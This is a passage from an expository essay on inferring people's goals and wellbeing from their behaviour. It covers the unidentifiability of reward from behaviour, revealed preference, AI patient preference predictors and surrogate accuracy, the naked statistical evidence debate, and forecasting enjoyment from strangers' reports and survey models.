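| Goal | Decision procedure | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoy some crisps without putting on weight | Plans sensibly, but gives in when a bag is open | (p, R) |
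| None, since all outcomes count the same | Does what she does, whatever her goal | (p_π, 0) |
| Do exactly what she does in each situation | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | (p_g, R_π) |
| Avoid doing exactly what she does | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | (−p_g, −R_π) |
| The opposite of the goal in the top row | Acts as the top row's planner would for the opposite of her goal | (−p, −R) |

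The reward function R_π gives 1 to whatever she does in a situation and 0 to everything else, so an agent who always takes the highest immediate reward reproduces her behaviour exactly. In the next row, her actions have a reward of −1, the lowest available, and the planner always picks the lowest reward, so the two reversals cancel out. The bottom row reverses both parts of the realistic pair in the same way.

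When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that contains a fitting pair can also produce π by applying the planner to the goal, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π. The three degenerate pairs in the middle of the table need only π and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as any fitting pair can be. Reversing both parts of a pair also takes very little code, so simplicity cannot distinguish the owner's real goal from its opposite.

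These proofs assume a programming language in which such operations are short, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the realistic pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. A realistic planner has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, for example that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so behaviour alone does not determine these details.

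Nobody would seriously suggest that the pantry owner is trying to gain weight and failing. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people constantly make such judgements about one another and often reach the same verdict. They argue that people rely on shared *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that neither behaviour nor a preference for simpler explanations supplies these assumptions.

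A common assumption is that people are *noisily rational*, meaning they choose an action with probability proportional to e raised to its value. This rules out the reversed planners. But it would treat Leo's clicks as evidence that he values gossip, because it allows only for random mistakes, not the same mistake every day. Owain Evans and colleagues instead assumed particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and inferred people's preferences and the strength of their biases together. The temptation term in Leo's example is one such assumption.

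It can also help to look at how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Only an unlikely combination of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is betting confidently. Alice calls his bet, and two opposite goals could explain why. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that his hand is better.

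An investigator who could see that Alice's decision depended on the cards, and that she would call only if she expected to win, could tell that she wanted the money. The investigator would still need to know which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner. In ordinary life, people would watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but they would also be making assumptions about her. The two cases differ in her reason for calling, so a model of her reasons can support conclusions about her goals that a perfect forecast of her behaviour cannot.

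Asking Alice does not avoid the problem entirely, because what she would say is also part of her policy. An observer who relies on her answer assumes that she is sincere and knows what she wants. That is usually far more plausible than assuming she wants whatever she does, although the choice-blindness experiments show that it can be false.

### Choice as evidence of a person's good

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer behavior based on what people choose, without assumptions about their minds. The idea of *revealed preference* grew out of this theory. It holds that a woman who takes an apple when she could have had a pear shows that she prefers the apple. If getting what one prefers is also what makes life go well, accurate predictions of people's choices contain a good deal of information about what is good for them.

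The philosopher Daniel Hausman rejects both steps, most fully in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012). Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so a man who eats a poisonous mushroom believing it is harmless has not shown that he prefers to be poisoned. Hausman also argues that a person's good does not consist in satisfying their preferences, because people can prefer things that are bad for them or that do not affect them. He treats preferences as evidence of what is good for someone only when that person is choosing with their own interests in view, is well informed, and is competent to judge. Under those conditions, what they prefer is probably good for them, whether that good consists in pleasure or in something else.

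Clicks often don't meet these conditions. A user who shares an appeal for a missing child is thinking of the child, not their own interests, and someone who opens a story cannot yet know whether it lives up to its headline. Leo's click reflects poor judgement, at least by his own standards. A rating given after reading a post is better informed than a click, but it may not be about the reader's interests either. The young adults who wanted politically varied news may have wanted it out of civic duty. The company cannot tell from a click record which conditions hold, so it needs other evidence to know when its predictions are relevant to a user's good.

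Defenders of revealed preference can reply that outsiders have no better evidence of what a person wants than her choices. Someone who pays for a thing gives up something else to get it, whereas she can say she wants serious news without giving up anything, and saying so makes a good impression. Outsiders also know much less about her circumstances than she does. If they can set aside any choice that seems mistaken to them, they may substitute their own tastes for hers, much as Meehl's clinicians saw "broken leg" exceptions that didn't exist.

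This is a good argument against an engineer who hides gossip from everybody because he thinks it worthless. It is a much weaker defence of relying on clicks, because clicking takes hardly more effort than answering a survey question. Outsiders also have evidence besides clicks. Kleinberg and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which people who disconnected from social media reported being happier on average, which click records could not have shown. Some of those people may still have been better off online.

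Choices can also conflict. The pantry owner chose small bags in the shop but chose to finish the large one at home. A defender of revealed preference might give more weight to the choice in the shop, because she made it calmly and knew what would happen with a large bag in the house. These reasons are sensible, but they are close to Hausman's conditions, and they depend on knowing how she chose as well as what she chose.

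## Predicting the treatment wishes of patients who cannot speak for themselves

Doctors cannot ask a patient in a coma what treatment she wants. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stopped at home. The lack of oxygen severely damaged her brain, and six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on artificial feeding. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about whether she would have wanted the feeding to continue.

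In many countries, a *surrogate*, usually a close relative, decides for a patient who cannot. The usual standard is *substituted judgement*, under which the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates the counterfactual question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances, had she been able to, from the moral claim that the surrogate ought to make that decision. A prediction can help only with the question. Surrogates often have to guess, because most people never write an *advance directive*, a document stating which treatments they would accept, and many directives do not cover what actually happens. Medical knowledge may not determine the choice either. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) points out that the best option often depends on how the patient would weigh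 its risks and benefits.

### How often relatives are right

Researchers cannot ask an unconscious patient whether a surrogate has predicted their wishes correctly, so they describe imaginary situations to patients who can still answer and separately ask their surrogates to predict the replies. One study asked patients to imagine that a stroke had left them in a coma for months, on a breathing machine and unlikely to wake up, and to say whether doctors should try to restart their heart if it stopped. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 predictions. The surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time.

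*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007), a later article by the same researchers, summarises the review. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than next of kin appointed under state law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy. Doctors were even less accurate in several studies. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, includes some evidence that discussion helps. In one study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had talked about the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. In another, of 60 pairs, surrogates were more accurate after hearing the patient discuss their values with a researcher. Both studies are small, and families who talk about death may also know each other better in other ways.

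Surrogates' 68 per cent accuracy is clearly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question, although writers on this subject often say that surrogates do hardly better than chance. A more demanding test is to compare surrogates with a rule that gives every patient in the same situation the same answer. Shalowitz and colleagues derived such a rule from opinion surveys. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise does not. In the scenarios to which they could apply it, the rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and surrogates were right in 78.4 per cent.

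On average, surrogates who had known the patient for years predicted no more accurately than a rule that contained no information about the patient. The comparison somewhat favours the rule because the researchers left out scenarios that the surveys didn't cover. They also had to decide what the rule predicted when a scenario described recovery as "unlikely" without giving a number. The rule and the surrogates may have been right about different patients, even though their average accuracy was equal. For example, a daughter might correctly predict that her father wants to stay alive in a coma, which the rule always gets wrong, and then make a mistake about a scenario that the rule gets right.

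Even an ideal predictor would make mistakes, because people change their minds. A predictor with a perfectly accurate record of what someone wanted at sixty could still be wrong about what she would want at seventy. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review suggesting that about 30 per cent of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably.

### From a survey to a patient's own words

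Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed rule in 2014, the *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes it, researchers would survey many people about their preferences in imaginary medical situations and record their age, sex, ethnicity, marital status, education, occupation, religion and where they live. The survey could also ask about general attitudes and experiences. A statistical model would then find how preferences vary with these facts and estimate the probability that a particular patient would want a particular treatment.

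Shalowitz and colleagues had already illustrated this with an invented example. A highly educated Native American man of seventy has severe Alzheimer's disease and develops pneumonia. If 90 per cent of highly educated Native American men over fifty would refuse antibiotics in that situation, the doctor has strong evidence that he would refuse them. But if the doctor relies on this figure for 100 such men, ten of them will go without antibiotics they would have wanted. This is a shortcut predictor. Unlike the professor who broke his leg, these ten men may have nothing in their records that distinguishes them from the other ninety.

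*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first working patient preference predictor based on machine learning. The data came from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of ageing, who had said whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart and breathing stopped. The researchers trained one model on demographic facts, another on facts likely to be in a medical record, and a third on richer information about the person's preferences. The highest accuracy on held-out data was 70.6 per cent, and all three models predicted people's answers better than their partners did.

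In Swiss survey data, about 65 per cent of respondents say they would want resuscitation. If the proportion was similar in this sample, predicting "yes" for everybody would be right about 65 per cent of the time, and the best model improved on that by only five or six percentage points. The model also learned from hundreds of other people's answers to the same question, which gave it an advantage over the partners like the one the computer had over friends in the Facebook studies. The result is good evidence that a model can do better than a partner at this task, but weak evidence that the model has learned much about individuals.

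Earp and colleagues propose a *personalised patient preference predictor*, a language model trained further on one person's words, such as emails, blog posts, recorded conversations with doctors, or answers to questions about imaginary treatments. The person could also make a series of choices designed to reveal how she trades one value against another. If there were too little of this material, relatives could supply what they knew about her. Engineers could give medically relevant material more influence by training the model on it more often than on, say, a list of purchases. The model would predict which treatments the patient wanted, how she wanted others to decide for her, and how sure she was about both.

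Earp and colleagues expect a model trained on a patient's own texts to be more accurate than one based on demographics, and to reflect the patient's own reasons more directly. The second expectation is plausible for some material. If S had written to a friend that she would rather die than lie in bed for years like her grandmother, her letter would give both a wish and a reason for it. But a model trained on her texts can also use her spelling, her hobbies or the time of day she writes, and nothing in the method makes it rely on her reasons instead. If her texts contain nothing about illness, the model must rely on what it has learned about people in general. Earp and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they write that a patient need not resemble people of a similar background for the predictions to be valid.

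No one had formally tested the personalised predictor when it was proposed. Its proponents relied on related successes, such as a language model trained on Daniel Dennett's writings that answered new questions much as he did. But imitating a philosopher's published arguments is a different task from predicting whether he would accept a feeding tube. Treatment decisions often resemble dilemmas, and the tests of simulated individuals showed that a long interview could improve predictions of survey answers without improving predictions of choices in dilemmas. According to *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), language models had earlier predicted average patient choices with about 70 per cent accuracy, but a surrogate has to choose as one particular patient would. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) rejects the personalised predictor and proposes a different AI system in its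 place.

### The blue bus and the hospital

In *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, Sharadin (2018) asks whether doctors might do wrong by relying on a predictor even if it were very accurate. He starts from a puzzle in the law of evidence, adapted from *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a 1945 Massachusetts case.

A blue bus hits Jane's car. The Blue Bus Company runs 99 per cent of the blue buses in her city and the Red Bus Company runs the other 1 per cent. A somewhat reliable witness says that the bus belonged to Red Bus. Jane sues Blue Bus, and under the civil standard of proof she should win if her claim is more likely true than false.

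To put a number on the witness, suppose that he identifies the company correctly 80 per cent of the time. Of 1,000 accidents involving blue buses, about 990 would involve Blue Bus, and he would wrongly name Red Bus in 198 of them. About ten would involve Red Bus, and he would name it correctly in eight. So when he names Red Bus, the probability that the bus really belonged to Blue Bus is

198 / (198 + 8) ≈ 0.96.

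Yet most American courts would not find against Blue Bus on this evidence. If the two companies instead ran equal numbers of buses, and the same witness said that the bus belonged to Blue Bus, the probability would be only 0.80, but a court could well find for Jane. Legal scholars call the market share *naked statistical evidence*, and most of them think that a verdict also needs evidence about this particular bus.

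Sharadin applies the puzzle to a hospital case. A man has written an advance directive refusing extensive palliative care in exactly his current situation. The hospital's ethics board finds that 99.94 per cent of people with his characteristics want such care. It concludes that he wants it too, despite his directive, and the doctors provide it. Sharadin stresses that nobody recommends doing this.

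The board's reasoning can be set out like the bus calculation. Of 10,000 people like him, 9,994 want the care and six do not. If one in every 100 people who want it signs a refusal by mistake, there will be about 100 mistaken refusals and six genuine ones, so about 94 per cent of the refusals are mistakes. If only one in 100,000 makes this mistake, nearly all the refusals are genuine. The conclusion therefore depends on how often people sign refusals by mistake, which the board cannot learn from the man's age, sex and education. This is one good reason why real hospitals should follow the directive.

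But Sharadin can choose the figures so that overriding the directive is more likely to give the man what he wants. The man then cannot object that he will probably get the wrong treatment. He also cannot object that the board ignored his directive, if he wrote it only to get the treatment he preferred. Many people will still feel that he has been wronged, and Sharadin considers two explanations.

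According to the *autonomy diagnosis*, the board treats the man's preference as a product of his group membership, when he formed it for his own reasons and could have revised it. Blue Bus can similarly complain that its market share did not make anyone drive badly, and that the court should look at how the company trained its drivers.

The *debunking diagnosis* is that nobody has been wronged and that the feeling has another source. Suppose a dinner guest knows that his host listens to NPR, an American broadcaster, and that NPR listeners tend to prefer wine to ale, so he brings wine. He need not think that she likes wine because of the radio, or that she did not develop the taste for herself. But if he explains his gift by saying "I know you listen to NPR", she may take him to mean this and be offended. Once he adds that he was only trying to bring something she would like, it would be unreasonable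 of her to stay offended. On this view, doctors who use a predictor do not insult the patient either, though they may sound as if they do.

Sharadin is tempted by the debunking diagnosis but does not argue for it over the other. He concludes only that if naked statistical evidence is a serious problem in court, people should worry about it in the hospital too. Earp and colleagues cite him among critics who think respect for autonomy takes more than accurate prediction, but his article does not go that far.

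Even the conditional is open to doubt. A court that lacks evidence can leave Jane to bear her own loss, because she has to prove her case. A hospital has no such neutral option, because withholding treatment from S is as much a decision as continuing it. A verdict also forces one party to pay another and usually implies fault, while a prediction about S does neither. Someone could therefore consistently accept the predictor while thinking that courts rightly reject market shares because a company should not pay for accidents it may not have caused.

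Another explanation of the legal puzzle does apply to treatment predictions. The philosophers David Enoch and Levi Spectre and the legal scholar Talia Fisher have argued that statistical evidence lacks *sensitivity*. If a Red Bus vehicle had hit Jane, Blue Bus would still have had 99 per cent of the buses, but a witness who saw the accident would probably have said something different. Similarly, if S had wanted the opposite treatment, her age, sex and education would have been the same, and so would a prediction based on them, but her letters would probably have been different. Sensitivity is a better argument for the personalised predictor than the fact that its data are personal, since a list of her purchases is personal too and might not have changed.

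### Reasons the patient would not endorse

A patient may get the treatment she would have chosen and still complain that "A decision was made for reasons I do not endorse" (*Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, 2024). Stephen John, the philosopher most closely associated with this objection, developed it in 2014 and returned to it in *Messy autonomy* (2018), a commentary on Sharadin. In its strong form, as Earp and colleagues present it, the objection is that people who decide for a patient should use only the reasons, values and evidence that the patient considered, or would have considered, in deciding for herself.

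Suppose Ruth, an eighty-year-old widow, would refuse a feeding tube because she watched her mother live on one for years. A predictor correctly predicts this because most widows of her age and education refuse one. Ruth never thought of being a widow as a reason to refuse, and would find the idea absurd.

John's principle covers evidence as well as reasons. It requires the doctors to leave out facts that Ruth would have left out, even if these facts would help them find out what she wanted. An objection only about reasons could be answered by pointing out that the doctors don't think of her widowhood as a reason either. Their reason for withholding the tube is that she would have refused it, and her widowhood is only part of their evidence for this, just as lights in a window can be evidence that a neighbour is awake without being the reason she is awake.

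This seems too strict as a general rule. Ruth could make up her mind without evidence about her own wishes, so she would never have consulted a survey of widows or her daughter's memory of what she said at Christmas. The doctors need different evidence because they have to predict what she would have decided.

David Wendler, one of the two people who proposed the original predictor, joined E. J. Jardas and David Wasserman in 2022 to defend it against six objections, including those from naked statistical evidence and non-endorsed reasons. They argued for building a full prototype and comparing its accuracy with that of current practice. They also thought a predictor could supplement a family's judgement without replacing it, and would help most where a patient has no family to ask. Some critics argued that patients want their relatives to decide. Jardas and colleagues answered that few patients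 still put this first once they learn how often relatives are wrong. Earp and colleagues quote a figure of 21.8 per cent for those who do.

The philosopher Collin O'Neil raised questions about the replies on statistical evidence and non-endorsed reasons. Earp and colleagues draw a weaker requirement than John's from O'Neil's commentary. A prediction should rest on information that the patient would regard as suitably connected to how her preferences formed, or at least would not reject as unsuitable. Ruth might well accept that her religion had shaped her views about death, but she might object to a predictor using her insurance status, because she would not want anyone to infer from a cheap policy that she expected less care. This requirement is more attractive because it lets the patient object to particular facts without ruling out every fact she would not have thought about.

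However, a fact that Ruth would reject may be a good predictor, and leaving it out makes her more likely to get a treatment she did not want. Only Ruth could say whether avoiding that matters more to her than excluding the fact. Jakob Thrane Mainz makes the related point that some patients have strong preferences about how others work out their wishes. Earp and colleagues answer that people could decline the predictor or exclude certain sources, such as old social media posts. That works for people who think about it in advance, but the predictor is mainly for people who never left instructions about their treatment, and many of them will not have left any about the predictor either.

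### The right answer on the wrong grounds

Suppose three predictions about Ruth agree. Her daughter remembers what Ruth said at her own mother's bedside and expects her to refuse the tube. Her brother expects the same, but only because he would refuse one himself. The statistical model predicts refusal from her age, sex and widowhood. All three are right, and the doctors would do the same thing whichever one they followed.

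Respect aside, the daughter's answer is still worth more because she can tell when new facts would change Ruth's choice. If the doctors explain that Ruth would need the tube for only three weeks and would then recover, the daughter can see that what Ruth dreaded will not happen, and expect her to accept. The brother will again go by his own feelings. The model's forecast will change correctly only if its survey covered short-term feeding or something close enough.

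A prediction that is right for the wrong reasons can still respect a patient, provided that those who use it are trying to follow her wishes and have not passed over better evidence of them. If Ruth's doctors ignored a letter explaining her wishes and consulted a table instead, they would be treating her own account of herself as unimportant, and she would have a complaint even if the table happened to be right. If there was no letter and nobody who knew her, using the table would be a way of trying to do what she wanted, and it is hard to see how a coin toss or the doctor's own preference would respect her more.

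Surrogates like Ruth's brother are common. Angela Fagerlin, Peter Ditto and colleagues found in 2001 that surrogates' predictions resembled the surrogates' own treatment wishes more closely than the patients' wishes. Ruth's brother would have given the same answer whatever she wanted, so his guess is no more sensitive to her wishes than a prediction based on her age. A relative who reasons that old people don't like machines is using a cruder version of the statistical model, without survey data.

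Earp and colleagues therefore warn against a double standard. They imagine a surrogate who correctly reports, after a recent conversation, what the patient would want, without knowing her reasons. Hardly anyone would say that this surrogate fails to respect the patient, so a predictor should not have to grasp her reasons either. But this surrogate is reporting what the patient said, and the report has authority partly because she said it. The comparison therefore supports a predictor that relies on her statements about treatment much more than it supports one that infers her wishes from her purchases or marital status. The fair comparison for that second predictor is the brother.

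If the alternative to a predictor is the brother's guess, objecting to statistical evidence gives no reason to prefer his guess, and accuracy becomes a good way to choose between them. Families may have other claims to a role in the decision. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made treatment decisions for someone else, 21 of whom supported the idea of a predictor. They wanted surrogates to decide how to use it, though, and some worried that hospitals would use it to refuse expensive care or that it would be biased against minorities. A doctor can also ask the brother why he thinks Ruth would refuse, and may learn that he is describing his own wishes. Earp and colleagues want their model to identify the statements behind each prediction so that people can check its basis too, and they warn that language models sound confident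 whether or not they have good grounds.

Surrogates who see the prediction and make the final decision may overrule it too often, as Meehl's clinicians did with their tables. A relative should be more willing to overrule it when she remembers something the patient said than when she merely feels that the patient was special. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) treats the barrier to using these models in hospitals as a design problem, because doctors who treat severe brain injuries may have very little time to consult one.

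### Wishes and the patient's good

Five of the 26 surrogates said they would not use a predictor because they had decided based on what was best for the patient, not what the patient would have chosen. A well-informed person's preferences can be evidence of what is good for them, but people often answer questions about treatment without knowing the odds. In Swiss survey data, only about 9 per cent of respondents correctly judged how likely a seventy-year-old was to leave hospital alive after out-of-hospital resuscitation. A model trained on such answers learns to reproduce choices that people might not have made had they known the odds. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless proposes using predicted preferences to improve decisions about a patient's best interests. The prediction would then be one piece of evidence, alongside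 the likely pain, the chance of recovery and what the patient could still enjoy.

Accounts of well-being disagree about whether S's wishes affect what is good for her. If the diagnosis is right and she has no experiences, a hedonist will say that continued feeding is neither good nor bad for her. On a desire-based account, it may still be bad for her if she would have hated to be kept alive this way, even though she will never know. A surrogate who accepts the hedonist's view can still follow her wishes, because substituted judgement rests on the idea that the decision is hers.

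## Predicting enjoyment from other people's reports

Forecasts of enjoyment are easier to check than forecasts of an unconscious patient's wishes, because the person can say afterward how the experience felt. Enjoyment also matters more than clicks or key presses, since almost everyone, not only hedonists, counts it as part of a person's good.

The Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert recommends predicting feelings by *surrogation*, which means finding someone who has been through an event and expecting to feel as they did. This kind of surrogate makes no decisions for anyone, unlike a relative who acts as a patient's surrogate.

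### A date and a verdict

Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, tested the method in two experiments, both described in National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*. In the first, 33 female students each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Beforehand, some women used the man's profile and photograph to predict how much they would enjoy the date. Others used only a stranger's report of how much she had enjoyed her own date with him. After making her forecast, each woman also received the information the other group had used, so all the women knew the same things before their dates. Forecasts based on the stranger's report were off by half as much as those based on the profile and photograph. The researchers count only 25 women in this comparison, probably because the first woman to meet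 each man had no earlier report to use.

In the second experiment, 88 students wrote a story, believing that someone would use it to sort them into one of three personality types. Type A was flattering, B was neutral, and C was unpleasant, describing people whose partners tend to leave them for someone more suitable. Half of the students read descriptions of all three types and predicted how they would feel about each. The other half learned only how one student from a separate group of 25 had felt on being labelled a C, and used that to predict their own reaction. The experimenters then told every student that they were a C. The errors of students who had relied on another person's reaction were 63 per cent smaller than those of students who had read the descriptions.

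Most participants thought a profile would predict their enjoyment better than a stranger's report, the opposite of what the researchers found. Of the women who went on dates, 75 per cent thought so about the date they had been on, and 84 per cent about a future date. Another 63 students, who heard about the second experiment without taking part, strongly favoured the written descriptions. According to Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), even the women who had made better forecasts with a stranger's report wanted a profile next time.

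The figure of one half is imprecise because the comparison included only 25 women. The report might also have influenced the date, since a woman who has heard that someone else had a lovely time may relax and have one too. Giving everyone the same information does not rule this out, because a report that pulled every woman's enjoyment towards the stranger's would make forecasts based on it look more accurate. A profile with a photograph also gives little information about how five minutes of conversation will go, so the experiment does not show how a report would compare with a long talk with the man's friends.

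The researchers report on Grantome, a database of research grants, that they later repeated the result with Koreans. Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting what we will like*, found that a stranger's report is sometimes as useful as a friend's, and that a friend's advice about how much a person will like something is sometimes no better than knowing how somebody else felt about it. People are therefore not always wrong to prefer a description or a friend.

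### Why a stranger's report works

Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe the main error that surrogation avoids. People overestimate how strongly and how long they will react to an event, partly because they forget that other things will occupy them and partly because they do not foresee how quickly they will come to terms with bad news. A report from someone who has lived through the event reflects both the distractions and the adjustment.

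A little arithmetic shows when this advantage is large enough. Let b be the mistake that people share when they imagine an event, and let s be the standard deviation of their actual reactions, roughly the typical distance from the average. A woman who relies on her imagination, and cannot foresee how she will differ from other people, has an average squared error of

b² + s².

If she copies a randomly chosen stranger, she avoids the shared mistake, but her own reaction and the stranger's both vary, so the average squared error is

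2s².

The stranger's report is therefore better whenever s is smaller than b. Suppose women rate a date with a certain man at 70 out of 100 on average, but would all have guessed 50 from his profile, so b is 20. If s is 10, the typical error is about 14 points with a stranger's report and 22 without. If s is 30, the errors are about 42 and 36, so imagining the date is more accurate. Averaging the reports of n strangers reduces the squared error to s²(1 + 1/n), so using twenty strangers instead of one nearly halves it.

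Surrogation doesn't require knowing why anyone enjoyed the date. The stranger may have liked the man's jokes or his interest in birds, but the forecaster sees only a number. Surrogation is a shortcut predictor that uses another person's reaction as its correlate. In the second experiment, it probably provided no information about individual students either. They all received the same verdict, and unless the researchers matched each student with a similar person, the differences between the reports were unrelated to who read them. The reports could correct a shared mistake about how bad the verdict would feel, but they couldn't show which students would be more upset by it.

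The method should fail for people with unusual tastes. If twenty strangers rate a date at 70 on average, a woman who cannot bear constant joking might still rate the same date at 30, and asking two thousand strangers would not correct the 40-point error. She would do better to ask people who share her tastes, but she can identify them only by comparing reactions to things they have both tried, and a newcomer has little to compare. Old reports are also less useful, because people are bad at remembering how happy they were, as Gilbert told Harvard Magazine.

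Gilbert thinks people differ less than they suppose. National Geographic quotes his remark that an alien who knew one human being's likes and dislikes "would know a great deal about the entire species", since nearly everyone prefers warmth to cold and friends to enemies. He adds that people tend to live among others who share their preferences. His argument is convincing for events that are plainly pleasant or unpleasant. But people mostly want advice about choices between two decent options, such as the sea or the mountains, where differences between people matter most.

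### Life satisfaction from survey answers

A *regression tree* applies much the same method to thousands of strangers. Like the decision trees tested against simulated individuals, it sorts people into groups by a series of questions, then predicts that a new person will give their group's average answer. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) used such trees to predict how satisfied people said they were with their lives, using data on more than a million respondents to national surveys in Germany, Britain and the United States.

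Their best method, *gradient boosting*, adds up the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. They compared it with ordinary linear regression, first using standard facts such as age, health, income and marital status, and then using nearly everything in each survey (about 450 variables in Germany and Britain, and 67 in the United States). They left out direct measures of well-being and questions about mental health. The table shows the share of the variation in life satisfaction that each method accounted for on held-out data.

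| | Standard facts, linear | Standard facts, boosting | All variables, linear | All variables, boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 10% | 13% | 28% | 32% |
| Britain | 13% | 13% | 22% | 24% |
| United States | 12% | 14% | 27% | 28% |

More information about people improved the forecasts much more than a better algorithm did. Even with the German figure of 32 per cent, a typical error is still √(1 − 0.32), or 82 per cent, of what it would be if the model predicted the national average for everybody.

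Part of the remaining variation is noise. When people answer the life-satisfaction question twice, their answers correlate about .59. If each answer combines a stable state with a passing mood, the correlation equals the stable state's share of the variation, so no predictor could account for more than about 59 per cent. Oparina and colleagues conclude that the surveys account for roughly half of the predictable variation. They report similar findings for pleasant and unpleasant feelings, which matter more to a hedonist than life satisfaction does.

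To find the strongest predictors, the researchers shuffled one variable's values among the respondents at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. Health and personal relationships were among the most important predictors in every country. Household income and being able to pay for health care also ranked highly in the American data. Worrying a great deal was near the top in Germany and Britain, and feeling very relaxed was in the British top three. Worry and relaxation are close to well-being itself, so some of the accuracy comes from using one report of how people feel to predict another.

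Other studies have not clearly done better. *Identifying the top predictors of student well-being across cultures* reports that a model with 37 predictors explained 33.6 per cent of the variation in students' life satisfaction, and the top five alone explained 31.2 per cent. In *Psychological distress, digital behavioral risks, and physical activity*, a smaller and later study, none of six algorithms explained more than 13 per cent on a test set of about 296 people, and linear regression did best.

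*Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (Khan, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) reports an accuracy of 93.8 per cent in a Danish survey of 19,000 people. If 93 per cent of the respondents were satisfied, always answering "satisfied" would be almost as accurate, with a macro F1 score of about 48. The model's macro F1 score was 73, so it must identify some of the dissatisfied, but the accuracy figure doesn't show how many it misses.

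Even a precise forecast of satisfaction would not show what would raise it. In the German data, predicted satisfaction stops rising once household income, adjusted for family size, reaches about 50,000 euros a year. This pattern comes from comparing people with different incomes, so a man on 60,000 cannot conclude that a pay rise would leave him no more satisfied. He may differ from people on 90,000 in ways the survey did not measure. Oparina and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational and name causes as the next thing to study.

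### Knowing that and understanding why

Someone who sees 14 degrees on a working thermometer knows that the bedroom is cold, even if she has no idea why. Many epistemologists, called reliabilists, hold that a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a reliable process, whether or not the believer can explain how the process works. To understand why the room is cold, she would also have to connect the temperature with its cause, such as an open window.

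In "Understanding Why" (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills argues that knowing the explanation for something is not enough to understand why it is so. If a plumber tells a tenant that her bedroom is cold because a valve has stuck, she knows why it is cold. On Hills's account, she understands why only if she can use the explanation, for instance by putting it in her own words and working out what would happen if a different valve stuck. Paulina Sliwa replies that understanding why is just knowing why. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, accepts that it involves such abilities but thinks they are the kind people use in ordinary knowledge of facts, not a practical skill like riding a bicycle. This dispute hardly affects surrogation, because a stranger's rating of 85 comes with no explanation.

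The rating may still give knowledge. A child who has never touched a hot stove can know from other people that it would hurt, because almost everybody reacts in the same way. Since pain is bad for the child on almost any view, she also knows something about what is good for her, without knowing anything about nerves. Most enjoyments vary more. Suppose Nadia is considering a cookery course that a previous student rated at 85. If ratings typically differ from the average by 20 points, she could easily end up at 60. She has evidence that she will probably enjoy the course, but she does not know that she will. Her evidence also has the same weakness as the blue bus company's market share, since the rating would have been 85 even if Nadia hated cooking with other people.

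Suppose the previous student enjoyed the course because the teacher was funny. When that teacher leaves, the rating stays at 85 until someone takes the course with the new teacher. A friend who understood why people liked the course could lower her forecast immediately, just as an observer who knew what a trip to the cinema involves could allow for the professor's broken leg.

Nadia could also assess an explanation. If the friend says Nadia will enjoy the course because the students cook in pairs, Nadia may reply that she dreads working with strangers. She can check a bare number only indirectly, by asking how often such numbers have been right and for whom. That may be enough for choosing an evening class, but it is less satisfactory if a program advises her to leave her husband, because she would have to act without being able to tell whether the advice took account of everything important.

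Recognising exceptions takes the same kind of understanding. Nadia lost her sense of smell after an illness, and a friend who knows that much of the pleasure comes from tasting the food will see that the loss matters. A survey model would need data from enough people without a sense of smell to account for it. But if the friend is wrong about where the pleasure comes from, she will make the mistake Meehl saw in clinicians and find exceptions that do not exist.

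The 2009 experiments show how easily people mistake information for understanding. The women with profiles could all have given reasons for their forecasts, but their forecasts were worse. They did not understand why they would enjoy the date, because understanding requires a roughly correct explanation. The experiments therefore show that a shortcut can predict better than a poor explanation, but not how it would compare with a good one. When Nadia has only her imagination and a stranger's rating, she should usually trust the rating, unless she knows a definite fact about herself or the course that the rating doesn't reflect.

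### Whether enjoyment is enough

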